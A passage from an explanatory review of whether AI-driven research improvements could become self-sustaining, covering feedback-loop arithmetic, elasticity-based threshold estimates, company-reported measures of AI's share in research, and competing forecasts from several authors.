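For areas without a proof checker, Schaul proposes that models play many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A separate critic would select which games to keep. It could evaluate a game by its results, which may be easier than evaluating every answer, but this still requires a way to distinguish good results from bad ones. The paper includes no experiments.

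### When improvements feed on themselves

Suppose one improvement in AI makes research more productive and so leads to another. If each round of improvement is g times as large as the last and the first has size 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

When g is below 1, this total never exceeds 1/(1 − g). When g is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

| g | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
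|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

The limit applies to the effects of a single improvement. If people add a new improvement of size 1 every round, progress continues even when g is below 1. With g at 0.5, progress settles at 2 per round, twice the pace without feedback, but it would still shrink toward zero if people stopped adding improvements.

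In practice g will change. If it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round, the gains grow at first and then fade, adding up to about 8.4 times the first gain. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they expect such spurts because AI will speed up some parts of research more than others. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no further improvement to it can make training more than twice as efficient.

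Each development cycle also takes time. In Burtsev's model, a cycle can multiply an improvement by at most the reproduction number, even with unlimited research activity. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the improvement can at most double every six months.

Developers also learn from one another, so a field can cross the threshold for self-sustaining growth before any one laboratory does. Suppose there are two equal laboratories, and an improvement at one leads to further gains 0.6 times as large there and 0.5 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain growth alone, but their combined feedback strength is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

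### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that speeds up with no increase in outside inputs such as staff and compute. It requires that

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They set the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, based on the relationship between compute and scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%.

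Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with early 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero, and spread the gain over the 16 index points between two Claude models, which gives about 9% per point. This implies a feedback strength of 0.56, a little over half the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. They think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, in which case the feedback would be weaker.

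However, the average value of a point can be low even if its value has risen recently. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, each of those four would have raised productivity by 19%, which is already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to increase, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

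Other figures in the same paper lead to different answers. One estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the present loop would already exceed it. The paper's alternative method points the other way. It takes the value of better AI researchers relative to more of them, estimated at 0.15 to 0.3, and multiplies it by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. If that share were 20%, a point would be worth only 3% to 6%, but no laboratory has published the actual figure.

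Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate of its current strength is well below what Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, which shows that the data constrain the answer only loosely. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the Cunningham paper's authors call their calibration a first draft. They don't consider the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

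Even if the threshold is not reached, capability in this model may keep rising with constant staff and compute, but by a smaller percentage each year. Improvement could therefore be open-ended without ever becoming explosive. For a while, AI's progress might also accelerate in optimising algorithms but remain slow in work that is harder to check.

### Signs of acceleration

AI companies publish several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. The table combines figures from Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced. The figures in all but the last row are the companies' own.

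| Measure | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eight times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute used to run coding models | Grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
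| Daily spending on coding agents by the median researcher | Near zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain estimated by technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR survey |

These figures show that researchers use AI far more than before, but they are weaker evidence of how much faster research goes. Spending is a cost, and more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. People also misjudge their own productivity. A 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

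METR's later report on Anthropic, quoted by Noahpinion, offers more direct evidence. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. The report relies on private data and Anthropic's own capability index. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a commentary made with an advocacy group, Woodhouse says Anthropic has acknowledged that its pace could now be twice that of 2024–2025.

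Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated depends on the index used. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Claude Mythos was ahead of the earlier trend on Anthropic's index but roughly on trend on Epoch AI's. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. Naam, writing before METR's report, saw no sign that the rate of progress was still increasing.

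Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself, since feedback of 0.5 is enough to double the pace. More generally, Burtsev argues that rapid progress can come from more people and compute, and that a loop that has just become self-sustaining may look ordinary at first. He recommends measuring how much each generation of AI improves the productivity of the next, and how quickly further progress gets harder.

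Those who expect rapid acceleration emphasise what AI can already do. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) notes that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that current models can often complete them. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Some forecasts are much shorter. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon. Zvi shares much of this concern but warns that past data are noisy and that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates greatly.

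Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving major problems within a few years. In both fields, he says, persistence uncovers many easy gains. The comparison is strongest for software that a quick test can score, but an idea for a new architecture may need a costly training run to check. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large models. If that continues, automated researchers could produce better algorithms faster than compute becomes available to use them.
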